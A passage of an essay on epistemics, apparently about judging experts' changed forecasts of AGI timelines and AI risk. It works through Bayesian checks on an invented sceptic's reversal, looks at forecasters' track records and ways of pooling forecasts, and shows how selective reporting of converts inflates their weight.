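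Forecasting skill may not carry over either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that excellent forecasters in one field are not necessarily excellent in others, and that subject experts often forecast their own fields poorly. The superforecasters, for example, forecast AI progress poorly. Revising often is probably a good sign in any field, because it reflects how much information someone takes in. The right size for a revision depends on how fast the subject changes, so the size of someone's revisions is a weaker sign of skill in forecasting AI.

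### Eight checks on one changed mind

The research suggests several checks on an expert's changed view. The best one to start with is whether the same person answered the same question at known dates, because otherwise there may be no change to explain.

Suppose a newspaper reports in November 2026 that Helen Moss, an invented professor of machine learning and "leading sceptic", once expected AGI in 2060 and now expects it by 2032. A reader who defines AGI by intellectual work alone gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. The reader guesses that Moss would announce this change with probability 0.6 if AGI were coming by 2035, and 0.2 if it were not. From the headline alone, the reader would raise the estimate from 20% to 43%. In the table, "false alarm" is the chance that she would announce the change if AGI were not coming by 2035.

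| Check | What the reader finds | False alarm | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person? | Yes, the 2060 forecast was hers | 0.20 | 43% |
| Same question? | No, 2060 was for all jobs, including physical ones; for intellectual work she had said 2045 | 0.25 | 38% |
| Dated statements? | Yes, a 2022 blog post and a November 2026 interview | 0.25 | 38% |
| Stated reason? | She had thought AI could not make discoveries, and it has solved open problems in mathematics | 0.20 | 43% |
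| New at the time? | Yes, the results she cites were weeks old | 0.15 | 50% |
| Record of accuracy? | Of five forecasts of test scores, three were too low, one about right and one too high | 0.12 | 56% |
| Interest in the answer? | She co-founded a company that sells AI research assistants | 0.24 | 38% |
| Independent of others already counted? | No, the reader's 20% already reflects a colleague who cited the same results | 0.24 | 24% |

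The 2060 date was Moss's own prediction, so the identity check leaves the headline's weight unchanged. If it had been the average of a survey she took part in, the reader would have her present opinion but no evidence that it had changed. The wording check shows that her prediction moved by 13 years, not 28. Because she was less sceptical than the headline implied, her new opinion is less surprising and carries less weight. Without the dated blog post, the reader would have to rely on her memory of what she used to think.

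The expert's reason adds weight to her new view because she names the belief that changed and an event that bears on it. "Things are moving so fast" would have added none. Her reason is also new, which explains why she changed her mind now. If she had cited an argument from 2014, the reader would want to know why she hadn't accepted it earlier, and a good answer could restore some of the weight. Her record also helps because she has usually been too cautious, so she seems unlikely to raise a false alarm.

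Moss's company damages her credibility most, because it doubles the reader's estimate of the chance of a false alarm, though she may be sincere. Last, the reader applies the correlation formula. With a correlation of 0.6, two experts count as 2/1.6, or 1.25, independent ones, so Moss adds a quarter of an expert to the colleague the reader has already counted. The reader's final estimate is 24%.

The probabilities are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. But with these, the same professor would have moved the reader to 56% if she had not had the company and the reader had heard from her before her colleague. A reader who has already taken the mathematical results into account should not count them again because Moss mentions them, since she can add only her judgement of what they mean.

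### What a good record leaves out

An expert can be good at predicting AI systems' test scores and know little about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose Moss puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80% and the chance that it would then be catastrophic at 50%, for an overall chance of 40%. Her record with test scores is some reason to take the 80% seriously, but it has almost no bearing on the 50%. A reader who accepted her 80% but put the chance of catastrophe after AGI at 5% would arrive at 4% overall.

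Even for timelines, a forecaster's record on short-term questions is only indirect evidence. Goldman's astronomer has predicted eclipses before the one in 2130, but AGI has never arrived, so no one has a record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on whether a system will score above 90% on a test but poorly calibrated on when machines will match people's general abilities.

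The available track records also can't settle the largest disagreement between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that neither superforecasters nor subject experts were more accurate overall on short-term questions, so their scores give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters.

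Someone who therefore weights them equally still has to choose how to combine the forecasts. The tournament's two median forecasts of extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38%. Their simple average is 1.7%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, as Kahn's method does, gives 1.1%. The choice of method matters here, but much less than the choice of which forecast to believe.

An expert who never changes their mind may also be right. If AI improved at the pace they expected, they have no reason to revise much. An unchanged forecast is only a weak reason for suspicion, because the finding that people who re-enter the same forecast do slightly worse comes from questions on which relevant news kept arriving. A better test is whether what the expert expected by now has happened. Someone who predicted in 2020 that AGI would come in 2040 and that machines would be solving open problems by 2026 can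 reasonably stay at 2040. If they had instead predicted that machines would not solve open problems before 2035, they would need a good explanation for staying at 2040.

### Why a reversal alone proves little

People often find converts especially credible, and sometimes they are right to. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of mind can add weight to their testimony if it seems to rest on evidence and shows no sign of bias, but that a conversion is not enough by itself. One of his examples is Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the evidence for climate change and accepted in 2012 that people were its main cause. Another is Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who argued, against the consensus, that an object in the solar system might be an alien craft. Loeb may be willing to risk his reputation because he has good evidence,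 or because he enjoys the attention. The same two explanations could apply to researchers who announce that AI may soon kill everyone, or that their colleagues' fears are absurd.

A reversal also counts against an expert in one way, because either the old view or the new one must be badly wrong. Someone who was confidently mistaken before may be mistaken again, and the mistake belongs in their record of accuracy. But an expert who changes a reasonable view in response to surprising evidence is a better guide than one who doesn't. Which case applies depends on why the expert changed their mind.

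A committed sceptic's conversion carries weight because it would be unlikely if the sceptic's original view were right. Suppose a sceptic would convert with probability 0.3 if timelines were short and 0.05 if they were not. The conversion would then raise a reader's probability of short timelines from 20% to 60%. An expert who changes position every year is nearly as likely to convert either way, so their conversion would barely change the reader's estimate.

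However, this weight should be smaller because the public tends to hear about the experts who change their minds and not about those who don't. Suppose there are ten well-known sceptics like this one, who decide independently, and newspapers report any conversion among them. If timelines are not short, the chance that at least one converts is still 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If they are short, it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A reader who learns only that some well-known sceptic has converted should therefore raise their probability of short timelines from 20% to 38%, not to 60%.
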